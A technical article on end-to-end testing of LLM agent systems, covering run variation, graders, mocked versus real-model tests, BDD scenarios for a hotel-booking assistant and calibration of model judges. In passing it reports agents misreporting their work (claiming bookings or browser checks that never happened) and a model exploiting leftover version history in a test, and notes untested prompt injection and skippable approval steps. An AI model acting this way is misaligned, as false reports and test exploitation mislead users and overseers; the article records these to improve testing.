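# Testing LLM agent systems end to end: specifying behaviour and finding the cause of failures

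## Agent systems, random variation and the vocabulary of testing

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent system connects the model to tools, memory, instructions and often other agents. It turns the model's output into actions that the model cannot take by itself, such as issuing a refund, editing a file or looking up an order. Companies now use such systems in customer service, programming, research and general office work.

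Engineers usually test software by giving it a fixed input and comparing the output with the one they expect. This works badly for agent systems because the same request can lead to different actions on different runs, and several quite different results may be acceptable. Testing each part separately is not enough either, because a capable model can still fail when a tool returns the wrong record or the instructions leave out a rule. An end-to-end test therefore runs the whole system on a task and evaluates the result, or the record of how the system reached it.

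### A refund request from start to finish

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, uses a refund dispute as its running example. A slightly extended version shows all the parts in use.

A customer messages an online shop to ask for a refund on order A173. The message goes first to the harness, the software around the model, which assembles the model's input from the shop's instructions and refund policy, a list of the available tools, the customer's message, and whatever the system's memory holds about this customer. The model then produces a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments, here an order lookup with the number A173. The harness, not the model, runs the tool. It reads the text, queries the order database, adds the order record to the history, and calls the model again with this longer input. This time the output names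 the refund tool, and the harness runs it, which adds a row to the shop's refund table. A last model call produces a reply to the customer, and the system stops.

A run is one such attempt at one task, and a trace is the step-by-step record of it. Some traces hold only what each part of the system produced, while fuller ones also hold the input each part received. The end state is the condition of the environment when the run stops, in this case the contents of the shop's database. It needs a separate term because it can differ from what the agent reports. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which can finish with a message confirming the booking when the database contains no reservation.

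A component is any part that engineers can change or blame separately: the model, the prompt (its written instructions), a tool, the memory, the harness, or one agent among several. A system's performance depends on its combination of components. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the coding model Devstral-2 on the same 500 programming tasks with two harnesses. It solved 63.5% of the tasks with one harness and 34.9% with the other, so each figure measures the model and harness together.

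### Why two runs differ

The most familiar source of variation is sampling. A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a low one concentrates them on the highest-scoring tokens. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case for the refund request in which each possible action is a single token. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating to a human 1.35, asking a question 1.0 and refusing −1.0. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. A system that samples from these will look up the order in most runs but hand the customer to a human in about one in five.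 After that the runs have different histories, so every later model call receives different input.

Identical requests often give different text even at temperature zero, where the system always takes the highest-scoring token. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He traced this variation to the way servers group requests. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Batch size changes with the server's load, so token scores can shift slightly between identical requests, and a small shift can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. He sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80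 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". When He used routines that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers matched.

That repair used to slow generation considerably. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing deterministic modes in serving software take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, while its own method takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Besides batching, the reuse of earlier computations can also change a model's output. Servers save these computations and reuse them when a new request begins with the same text, as nearly every request from an agent does. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect by sending requests one at a time, at temperature zero and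 with a fixed random seed. With reuse switched off, repeated runs of 80 multi-turn tasks matched in every token. Switching it on changed 37.4% of the tasks' traces for one small model at its usual numerical precision, and 82.5% when the model's weights were compressed to four bits.

Such small differences can decide whether a task succeeds. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, ten on each task for each of twelve configurations. The share of tasks solved in a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points within a configuration, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread. Two temperature-zero runs produced identical text for 93 tokens, then one continued with a plan to search for a piece of code and the other with a plan to check the source. One searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other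 searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Further variation comes from outside the model call. Websites change, databases gain new rows, and tools time out. Tests of conversational systems often use a second language model to play the customer, and it varies for the same reasons as the agent. Runs can also affect one another if the test environment is not clean. Anthropic's engineers saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some tasks by examining the version history left by earlier runs. A provider may also update the model without notice. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) illustrates this with a support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after a silent update. Such an update changes the success rate itself, whereas sampling and batching mostly scatter individual runs around it.

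The evidence is mixed on how much this variation matters. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared 1,140 traces from six models and found that agents mostly called the same tools in the same order but with different arguments. The variation in arguments had no significant relation to success. But an argument can specify a drug dose, and *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found differences of this kind when it ran a small model five times on each of 50 simulated hospital tasks. In all 43 tasks where the model placed any order, the set of orders differed between runs, and in 28 the difference affected a medical code, a recorded value, a medication or a dose. In 22 of the 43, the benchmark marked all five runs as failures, so the score did not show that the orders differed. These rates come from weak models and probably do not carry over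 to strong ones, but a pass-or-fail score can hide differences between a strong model's runs too.

### How errors add up

Suppose a task takes 30 steps and each step succeeds 98% of the time. If the steps are independent and nothing repairs a mistake, the chance that all 30 succeed is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. A component that looks nearly perfect in isolation can thus produce a system that fails almost half its tasks. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) make the same calculation in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* for steps that succeed 99% of the time, and find that the chance of completing every step drops below 50% at 69 steps. They present it only as a baseline, because real agents depart from both assumptions.

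Agents can recover from some of their own mistakes. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors in traces of agents using computers and websites. The agents recovered on their own from 54.8% of the errors in a set of tasks on desktop and browser applications, and from 32.8% in a set of tasks on websites. Recovery typically took two or three steps. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, but only 18.0% when they recovered from some, which was no better than the 20.6% they completed when they recovered from none.

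The steps are also not independent, because a mistake stays in the history and later model calls build on it. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Part of that gap may only reflect harder tasks, which produce more failures of every kind. An experiment they also cite provides better evidence. When researchers inserted wrong answers into a model's history, its later accuracy fell. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this effect self-conditioning and, based on a manual reading of failed runs, estimates that something like it appears in roughly 20% to 48% of failures, depending on the benchmark.

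Dependence between steps can also raise the result above the baseline. In an extreme case, 2% of runs go wrong at every step and the other 98% never go wrong. Each step still succeeds 98% of the time on average, but 98% of runs are free of error instead of the baseline 55%. Testers therefore have to measure the success rate of whole runs directly, because they cannot calculate it from the success rate of single steps alone.

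In a small model from Wang and colleagues, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or lost for good. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of becoming lost. With no repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about 60% survive. The percentages are invented for illustration, but the comparison suggests that noticing and undoing errors can matter as much as avoiding them.

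### What counts as correct

In software testing, a "test oracle" is whatever is used to decide whether an output is right. An oracle is easy to write for a sorting program but not for the refund agent, because a polite refusal, a clarifying question and an immediate refund may each be right depending on the policy and the order, and the reply can be worded in many ways. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness here as a matter of distributions, meaning that the test has to allow legitimate variation and still catch real failures.

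A test of an agent system usually combines a behaviour specification with a grader. The specification states what the system must, may or must not do, precisely enough to check a run against it. The grader decides whether the run met the specification. It can be code, a person, or another language model, which is then called a model judge. Code is fast and consistent but tends to reject valid answers that its programmer did not foresee. A model judge can grade free text, but its verdicts vary between runs, as any model's output does, and need checking against those of human experts.

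Graders can check the end state or the path. Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced in most cases, since agents regularly find valid routes that nobody planned for. In one airline-booking test, the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result, and the grader marked the run as a failure. But an end state can look right after an unacceptable path. If the refund agent pays the correct amount without first verifying who is asking, the refund table looks the same as after a proper run. Anthropic's own sample test for a refund task therefore requires both a processed refund in the database and an identity check in the trace. As a practical standard for the specification, Anthropic suggests that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on a run.

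### Failure, decline and cause

Much confusion in this field comes from running together three questions that need different evidence.

*Did the run fail?* One run, a specification and a grader can settle this, provided that the specification and the grader are sound.

A single run gives almost no evidence of whether a system has got worse. A support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly will misroute some every day even if its performance hasn't declined. If its accuracy drops to 71%, three test runs in a row will still all succeed more than a third of the time. A regression is a loss of performance caused by a change to the system, and finding one requires comparing many runs from before and after the change. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a difference of two percentage points on their 500 coding tasks takes about nine full passes through the benchmark for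 each version, and a difference of one point takes 36. An average success rate can also hide unreliability that shows up in pass^k, the probability that k independent runs of the same task all succeed.

Failure attribution means identifying the component, and the step in the trace, that made a run fail. Wang and colleagues describe a difficult case. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner over the company chat where to find some code, then copy it and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run clearly failed, but an engineer could blame the renaming, the misdirected message, or the lack of any check during the long wait, and each diagnosis would call for a different repair.

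Researchers often look for a decisive error, a mistake whose correction would have made the failed run succeed, but not every failed run has an identifiable one. Of the 2,518 runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), 23% failed with no single decisive error, and another 14% contained a flagged mistake but succeeded.

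## Open-source agent projects: testing the parts and testing the whole

An engineer can diagnose a failure only after a test or a user reveals it. In open-source agent projects, most automated tests check individual parts of the system, and many run without a real language model. Surveys of these projects suggest which faults such tests miss and what testing the whole system would add.

### Replacing the model with a fixed reply

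A unit test checks one small piece of code in isolation. For the refund agent, it might check that the harness reads the model's request to refund order A173 and calls the refund tool with that number. Using a real model would make this test slow, expensive and variable, so developers often use a mock, which accepts the same requests as the model and returns a reply they wrote in advance. The documentation of LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, similarly describes unit tests as using mocks so that developers can check for exact behaviour.

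Mocked tests find bugs such as errors in retrying failed calls, reading the model's responses and assembling prompts. But the developer writes the mocked model's responses in advance, so these tests pass whether or not the real model would respond the same way.

*Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026), a guide from the software company Red Hat, uses an imagined update to an agent to illustrate the problem. All the unit tests pass, but once the update is in use, the agent searches the web unnecessarily whenever a user greets it, and answers "Hello" with nonsense. The code works as its developers intended, but the model chooses the wrong tool. The unit tests missed this because they used a mock in place of the model's choice. The guide recommends sending "Hello" to the running agent, with its real model, and checking that it calls no tools.

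### Where developers put their tests

For *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) collected about 127,000 test functions from 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications that use such frameworks. They read a random sample of 759 and recorded which component each one tested. Tools and similar resources, such as parsers and databases, accounted for 29.7% of the sampled tests in frameworks and 39.2% in applications. The model accounted for about 5% in both groups, and prompts for about 1%. In older machine-learning projects, tests of the model typically take up 24% to 30% of the testing effort.

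Some of this imbalance is sensible, because a developer can state exactly what a parser should return. Neglecting prompts is harder to defend, since a model update can make an old prompt work worse even if the project's code stays the same. But the study may understate how much developers test the model, because it counted only functions in files whose names begin with "test_" and would miss evaluation scripts kept elsewhere.

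A later survey, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026), examined whole repositories. It selected 157 agent projects from the code-hosting site GitHub. Each had at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow, and each let a model act through at least one channel, such as shell commands, file edits or a browser. Nearly half were agents for software engineering, including programming. For each project, reviewers recorded the channels, the safeguards on them, the tests, and the situations in which the agent might reach something sensitive.

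Of the projects surveyed, 137 (87.3%) had conventional software tests and 95 (60.5%) had tests of security or safety limits. Only 78 (49.7%) had benchmarks, adversarial scenarios or other evaluations of the kind that let the model choose its actions. This is the survey's closest figure to a count of projects that test the whole system, and it is probably too high, because a single evaluation script was enough to qualify.

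The largest gap concerned prompt injection, in which text in a web page, file or tool result contains instructions that divert the agent from its task. Eight projects had tests for this or similar attacks. Among the projects where the reviewers thought untrusted text could influence a later action, 97.8% had no such tests. The reviewers recorded whether a safeguard or test existed but did not check that it worked, and they did not measure how often they agreed with one another. The broad pattern is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

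### How thoroughly the tests exercise the code

A project can have thousands of tests that barely cover the code where the model and harness meet. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured this in ten popular systems, each with at least 10,000 GitHub stars. They traced the model's output through each program to find the harness code that depends on it, such as code that reads a tool request, picks the tool and decides whether to continue. On average, this code made up 22% of the lines but 32% of the branches, which are the paths a program can take at a decision.

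Line coverage is the share of lines that the tests run, and branch coverage is the share of branches. Neither shows whether a test would fail if the code contained a mistake. Xiong and colleagues therefore also used mutation testing, in which a tool inserts small deliberate errors into the code. The mutation score is the share of these errors that make a previously passing test fail.

| System | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
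|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 92.8% | 83.1% | 70.9% |
| OpenClaw | 56.7% | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| RD-Agent | 5.4% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Average of all ten | 44.3% | 41.2% | 33.6% |

These figures cover only the code that depends on the model's output. The existing tests missed about two-thirds of the inserted errors. Many of the missed errors were in code that no test ran, but about a quarter of all the inserted errors were in code that the tests ran, and the tests still passed.

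All ten projects used mocks extensively, so mocking alone does not explain the differences. Kimi Code, a coding agent, has reusable helpers that produce realistic model replies and valid sequences of calls, along with fake servers for the harness to connect to. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, also has many mocks, but its developers must rebuild much of the set-up for each new situation. In a sample of 700 decision points from the ten systems, tests exercised every outcome for 38% of those that handle tool actions but only 14% of those that coordinate the agent's work. Coordination often depends on a history built up over many steps, which is hard to write by hand.

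Better tests of the parts can still find many bugs. Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, a program that uses a language model to write tests with realistic set-ups. It found 122 bugs in recent versions of the systems, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 of the new ones by the time the paper appeared. One was in Browser Use, which removes passwords and other secrets before saving a record of the agent's actions, but missed a secret in a list nested inside another list. An end-to-end test would have found this only if its task produced such a list and its grader inspected the saved file.

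HarnessTester also missed most of the bugs in a harder trial, where it was given the locations of 250 past bugs that the projects' own tests had not exposed. It revealed 43 of them, while the best existing tools revealed two.

### Why parts that pass alone can fail together

In a real run, as in the refund example, each step changes the input for the next. A test of one part instead fixes the prompt, the history, the tool results and often the model's reply at values a developer anticipated. Each part can therefore meet its specification while the whole system does something nobody planned.

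In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 3,037 actively discussed bug reports from four open-source projects for failures of this kind. In 255 of the reports (8.4%), the bug appeared only when the model produced a particular kind of output and the harness handled it badly.

In one report about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the main agent started a helper for part of a task. The harness copied the main agent's conversation into the helper's input and added an instruction to treat the next message as the helper's own task. The helper's model did not follow the instruction. It behaved like the main agent and started helpers of its own. A unit test with a mocked helper would have confirmed that the copying worked but missed this failure, because the mock would have returned whatever its developer expected from a helper.

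In another Codex report, the harness shortened the history of a long programming task to a summary, as designed, but the summary left out the files the agent had already edited. The model then made a new plan and waited for the user, as if the work had not begun. Given only that summary, a new plan was reasonable, so examining the model's reply by itself would not reveal the fault.

Of the 255 bugs, 108 were silent, meaning the agent seemed to run normally and nothing warned the user that the result was wrong. In one case, an agent said it had run several checks in a browser, but the harness had no record of the tool calls. A grader that read only the final message could easily have accepted this claim.

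Safeguards can also fail when parts of a system are combined. Dai and colleagues identified 123 projects in which an action that the system checks in one mode might be available unchecked in another, such as an automatic mode. A unit test of the approval step would pass in such a project even if an agent could skip the step. For each route to a powerful action, they recommend a test that fails if someone removes the required safeguard.

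The bug reports also limit the argument for testing the whole system. About 92% of them did not depend on a particular reply from the model, so tests with a mocked model could in principle have caught many of those faults. But the true share of combined failures may be higher than 8.4%, because users can't report silent errors they don't notice.

### The case for testing inside the system

In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026), Kohl, Kruse and colleagues at BMW and Amazon Web Services argue that developers rely too much on acceptance tests, which judge a finished system from the user's point of view. They say these tests are slow, need expensive test environments and are hard to automate, because someone or something has to judge free text. Conversations also branch, and developers may have to test every branch in several languages. When a test fails, it is often hard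 to tell why from the final answer. If an agent does not book a trip, for example, the cause could be a wrong password or a full flight.

Some developers try to design agents that need fewer such tests. *Experience Report Handbook for Agent Development* (2026) advises moving as much functionality as possible out of the model and into ordinary tools that developers can unit-test. This leaves less for the model to get wrong, but the model still has to choose the right tool.

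Kohl and colleagues propose structural tests, which examine the steps inside the system. The harness records a trace of each turn in the conversation, with a separate entry for each model call, tool call or use of memory. The tester writes assertions, which are conditions that the trace must satisfy, such as "the agent called the customer-update tool with this phone number". If a condition is false, the test fails and can stop the release of a new version. The tester can use mocks to make the model's replies repeatable when needed.

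One of their examples is an assistant for drivers. The tester scripts the opening of the conversation with a mocked model, which asks for permission to diagnose the car, looks up the vehicle and the customer, and reports that everything is fine. The customer then asks for winter tyres next Monday, and the test switches to the real model. The test passes only if the agent lists the available appointments and books one with the correct appointment number and reason. The scripted opening brings the conversation to the same point every time, while the real model still makes the decisions being tested.

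A simpler test of the same assistant uses the real model throughout. A customer gives a new phone number, and the test checks that the agent looked up the customer's record and updated it with that number. To test another language, the developer translates the customer's message and leaves the assertions unchanged, so nobody has to judge a reply in that language.

Their other example is an agent that diagnoses faults in cloud computing services. Many services can produce similar error messages, so one test checks that the agent looked at the system's design before reading its logs. Another test mocks the tools instead of the model, so the engineers don't have to break a real cloud account. The mocked tools return the symptoms of a changed network rule, and the test checks whether the agent identifies the cause.

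The case studies are good evidence that these methods are practical, but weak evidence that they save time or improve quality. Kohl and colleagues report that their developers found causes faster and could run more tests automatically, but they did not compare teams with and without structural tests, and they acknowledge that measuring the benefits would take a large study. The driver assistant's tests covered 96% of its code, but that code had only 136 statements.

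Their objections are strongest against tests that look only at the final answer. An end-to-end test can also record a trace and check the steps, as the phone-number test does, which gives more information about causes. It is still slower and more variable than a mocked test, but it includes the model's choices. Kohl and colleagues suggest that a test with a mocked model can confirm that the agent called the right tool with the right arguments, but the tester chose both the tool and the arguments, so a pass shows only that the harness carried out the request.

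### What each kind of test can detect

The names for these tests are inconsistent. In LangChain's documentation, an "integration test" makes real network calls. In the work of Kohl and colleagues, it usually has a mocked model, and Red Hat uses the term for a check that the system is installed correctly. Sorting tests by what actually runs and what the grader receives is clearer.

| What runs | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
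|---|---|---|
| One component, with any model mocked | Errors in parsing, retries, prompt assembly and tool code | The real model's choices; faults that need several components |
| Several components with a mocked model, checked through the trace | Lost history, wrongly passed arguments, mishandling of a rare reply that the tester scripted | The real model's choices; replies that nobody thought to script |
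| The whole system, checked by its final result | Any failure visible in the result, including one caused by the model's choices | An unacceptable path to a correct result; usually the cause of a failure |
| The whole system, checked by its result and trace | Wrong tools, arguments or order of steps, as well as wrong results | Failures outside the chosen tasks or too rare to appear in the runs; often the component at fault |

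Kohl and colleagues recommend using all these levels, with many cheap tests of the parts and fewer tests of the whole, run only after the cheap ones pass. Red Hat runs unit tests on every proposed code change and tests the live agent overnight. It also advises waiting until an agent's design has settled, because frequent changes to its tools and prompts soon make the expected results outdated.

Tests with a real model also need repetition. Red Hat sends each query eight times by default, and in its example the agent passes if it chooses the correct tool in at least 85% of the runs, or at least seven of the eight. (Red Hat calls this "pass@k", but it is a success rate, unlike pass^k, which requires every run to succeed.) If the runs are independent, an agent that chooses correctly 90% of the time has about a 19% chance of failing this test, while one that chooses correctly only 75% of the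 time has about a 37% chance of passing. More runs would reduce both errors, but each run adds to the cost.

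## A hotel-booking assistant: behaviour written as Given-When-Then scenarios

Red Hat's greeting test needs only one line of specification: when a user writes "Hello", the agent should call no tools. A hotel booking needs a longer one, because someone has to decide which details the agent must ask for, what it may assume, and what it should do if the guest changes the dates halfway through. The people who know the answers often work for the hotel and do not program. Behaviour-driven development (BDD) is a way of writing these decisions down so that the hotel's staff can read them and a computer can check them.

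### From a conversation to a check

The programmer Dan North developed behaviour-driven development (BDD) in the early 2000s while teaching test-driven development, in which programmers write each test before the code it checks. Learners kept asking where to start, what to test and what to call their tests. North found that many of these questions went away when he replaced the word "test" with "behaviour" and named each test with a sentence about what the program should do. In late 2003 he began writing JBehave, a testing tool built around this vocabulary. About a year later he and the business analyst Chris Matts extended the idea to requirements with a three-part template: *given* a starting situation, *when* an event occurs, *then* certain outcomes follow.

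The template is only part of behaviour-driven development (BDD), which the software consultant Liz Keogh defined in 2013 as "using examples to talk through how an application behaves" (quoted in Wikipedia's *Behavior-driven development*). *Behaviour Driven Development Scenario Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) divides the work into discovery, formulation and automation. During discovery, developers, testers and business staff discuss concrete examples. For a cash machine, a developer might propose refusing any customer whose account is empty. A banker might then point out that some customers have an agreed overdraft, so the group would need separate examples for an account in credit, one within its overdraft limit and one beyond it. During formulation, the group writes each example as a scenario, usually in a plain-text format called Gherkin.

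Step definitions connect the sentences to code so that the scenarios can run automatically. *An Agent-Based Approach for Automating Behavior-Driven Development* (Alcântara Júnior, Costa and Montandon, 2026) gives an example from Cucumber, the most widely used BDD tool. Alice has 234.56 in her account and tries to withdraw 200.00, and the withdrawal should succeed. The first step definition matches the "Given" sentence, extracts the name and the balance, and creates an account. The second calls the program's withdrawal function and stores the result, and the third raises an error if that result is not "successful". In another scenario, Hamza has only 198.76 and the program should decline the same withdrawal. This scenario reuses the first two definitions and needs a new one only for the declined result. Once the definitions exist, someone who cannot program can add cases by changing the names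 and amounts.

A scenario step can read well even when the code behind it checks nothing useful. In the *Tutorial* for behave, a BDD library for Python, the code behind "When we implement a test" only confirms that true is not false. That is harmless in a tutorial, but *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) points out that a scenario can pass even when every step definition is empty. Reviewers therefore have to read the step definitions as well as the scenario.

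### Booking a room

In April 2024 the software consultancy Equal Experts published an early example of BDD applied to an LLM agent system. In *How to evaluate conversational assistants powered by LLMs*, its data engineer Pedro Sousa (2024) explains that a tester cannot write the user's side of the conversation in advance, because what the user should say next depends on what the assistant has just said. A guest's scripted third message may answer a question that the assistant never asked. Sousa therefore had a second language model play the guest, with a personality and a goal.

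*Test Conversational Assistants with BDD* (Sousa, 2024) gives a worked example of an assistant that looks up hotels and their prices with the `find_hotels` tool and books rooms with the `make_reservation` tool. The scenario below is based on Sousa's description but does not use the original wording. John Smith is the cooperative guest in Sousa's first test, while the hotel, dates and price are invented.

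```
Scenario: A cooperative guest books a room
  Given John Smith wants a room at the Park Hotel from 10 to 12 May
  And the hotel search offers a room there at 120 euros a night
  When John talks to the assistant until the conversation ends
  Then the assistant makes one reservation, for John Smith,
       at the Park Hotel, from 10 to 12 May
  And the assistant asks for all the information it needs
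  And the assistant asks for nothing unnecessary
  And the assistant is polite and helpful
```

In Sousa's design, the first "Given" would become instructions for the model that plays John. The second would set up a mock of `find_hotels` that returns the chosen price. The "When" line would run a small program that passes messages between the simulated guest and the assistant.

The "Then" lines need two kinds of grader. `make_reservation` is also a mock, and it records each call. Ordinary code compares the recorded name, hotel and dates with those in the scenario, and the test fails if, for example, the assistant books until 13 May. For the last three lines, a model judge reads the conversation and scores it against the criteria. Sousa calls the first check deterministic and the second subjective, which is true of the grading, but the assistant's behaviour varies in both cases. The code will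 always reject a booking until 13 May, but the assistant may make that mistake in only one run out of ten.

Sousa used GPT-4 for both the assistant and the judge, and Mixtral, a cheaper model, for the guest. A second scenario replaced John with a less helpful guest. The assistant completed both bookings only after Sousa had revised the prompts several times in response to failed tests.

The example shows how to build such a test, but not that the method works better than others. Sousa does not report a success rate over repeated runs or compare the scenarios with other kinds of test. He adjusted the prompts until these two scenarios succeeded, so their success is weak evidence of how the assistant would handle other guests. He acknowledges that it still had trouble with many unusual cases. The tests were also slow and expensive, and the judge's feedback was not always accurate.

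Some tests failed because the simulated guest misbehaved, even though the assistant did nothing wrong. *ARIA* (2026) reports a similar problem with an LLM agent that tests the screens of car infotainment systems. The agent ran six scenarios five times each. Three gave the same result every time, while those with long sequences of steps were less stable. Most of the variation came from runs that stopped with an error before the agent reached a verdict, and the verdicts it did reach were consistent. Testers should therefore count broken test runs separately from system failures. Discarding broken runs unread is risky, however, because the assistant may have caused the problem, for example by confusing the simulated guest about the dates.

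The mocked reservation tool accepts every call, so the test would pass even if the real tool rejected the assistant's date format or the room had already gone to someone else. A fuller test would run the real tool on a test database, then check that the database contains exactly one new reservation, with the right details. The benchmark τ-bench, described in the next section, combines this kind of check with a simulated customer.

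### Checks that allow for variation

Like the refund agent, the booking assistant can word a correct reply in many ways, so a "Then" line should not require an exact sentence. Testers can instead check the end state or the tool calls, and use a model as a judge where those checks are not enough.

Even a check on tool calls can be too strict. The guest has no reason to care whether the assistant searches once or three times before booking, so the scenario should specify the reservation's arguments but not the number of searches, unless searches cost money. If the tool accepts dates in several formats, the step definition should convert them to one format before comparing them. A requirement about order, such as getting the guest's agreement before booking, needs a check on the sequence of actions. A later section works through such a check for a rule about cancelling reservations.

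Sometimes a tester can't say what the right result is but does know how two results should relate. For these cases, Huo and colleagues recommend metamorphic testing, which checks such relations. If John asks for the same room in French, or gives the length of his stay instead of a departure date, the assistant should make the same reservation. If he asks for a cheaper room, the new price should not be higher. Neither check requires the tester to know in advance which hotel the assistant will suggest.

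### How many runs have to pass

One successful run shows only that the assistant can make the booking. To learn how often it does, a tester runs the scenario many times and requires a minimum number of passes. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least m successes in n runs is:

P(at least m) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from m to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs succeed. Suppose the hotel wants 90% of bookings to succeed and requires at least 18 successes in 20 runs. For a system whose true success rate is exactly 90%, the chances of 18, 19 and 20 successes are about 28.5%, 27.0% and 12.2%, which add up to about 68%. A system that meets the target would therefore fail the test nearly a third of the time. A system with a true rate of 70% would pass only about 3.5% of the time.

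It is much harder to tell good systems from bad ones with only a few runs. Agentest, an open-source testing tool, has an introductory example called *basic scenario*, which runs three simulated conversations with a booking agent and requires 80% of them to reach the goal. Two out of three is only 67%, so all three must succeed.

| True success rate | Passes 3 of 3 | Passes at least 18 of 20 | Passes at least 17 of 20 |
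|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 92% | 98% |
| 90% | 73% | 68% | 87% |
| 80% | 51% | 21% | 41% |
| 70% | 34% | 3.5% | 11% |

Lowering the bar from 18 to 17 out of 20 lets through more good systems, but also more bad ones. Letting through more good systems and fewer bad ones requires more runs. A bar of 85 out of 100 is the same proportion as 17 out of 20 and takes five times as many conversations, but a system with a 90% success rate passes about 96% of the time, and one with an 80% success rate only about 13%.

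The required pass rate also depends on how serious a failure is. A hotel might accept an assistant that asks an unnecessary question in one conversation out of ten, but not one that books the wrong dates that often. The hotel could set a separate pass rate for each "Then" line instead of one for the whole scenario. Even a perfect score is weak evidence that an assistant is free of very rare failures. An assistant that double-charges guests in 1% of bookings has about an 82% chance of completing 20 runs without a double charge.

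These calculations assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Twenty conversations with the same polite John Smith measure only how the assistant treats that guest, not how it treats an impatient guest or one who changes the dates.

### Giving the judge criteria and checking its verdicts

A model judge works best with criteria so narrow that two people would apply them in the same way. For example, the judge can use the trace to answer "Did the assistant ask for the arrival date before it searched?", whereas "Was the assistant helpful?" leaves it to decide what matters. The judge receives the criteria, the conversation and preferably the tool calls, and returns a verdict on each criterion with a reason.

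Calibration means comparing a sample of these verdicts with human verdicts. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a framework for testing agents that use tools and images, three experts separately labelled 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. They received the same instructions, criteria and database changes as the judge, so differences in information could not explain a disagreement. The comparison should count failed runs that the judge passed separately from successful runs that it rejected, because overall agreement can hide the difference. If 95% of runs succeed, a judge that passes every run is right 95% of the time but finds no failures.

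Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) directly measured judges' errors on agent traces, using 931 runs of agents operating Android phones. Two to four people labelled each run as a success or a failure and settled disagreements by discussion. Before discussion, pairs of labellers agreed 88.4% of the time. The 30 judges, which combined six methods with five models, gave the wrong verdict on 9% to 24% of the runs.

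The judges differed in the kind of errors they made as well as the number. On runs that nearly all methods misjudged, judges built on GPT-5-mini mostly rejected successes, often because they relied too heavily on the last screenshot and missed a task completed earlier. Judges built on Qwen2.5-VL-72B mostly accepted failures, for example by overlooking that the user had asked for the *nearest* car park. When Wang and colleagues ran one method three times on the same 100 traces, its verdict changed on six with GPT-5-mini and on four with Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models may do better, but a team still has to measure that on its own task.

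Narrow criteria seem to help. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents that adapt to a user's preferences, the judge and human reviewers agreed on 95.7% of individual criteria across 100 runs, with a kappa of 0.89. The tasks and models differ from those of Wang and colleagues, so the narrower criteria may not explain all of the improvement. A judge's average score can also be close to the human one even when many of its individual verdicts are wrong, because the errors can cancel out. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for iPhone agents, found 148 criteria on which its main judge and people disagreed. The judge was too lenient on 79 and too strict on 69, so its average score stayed close to the human one.

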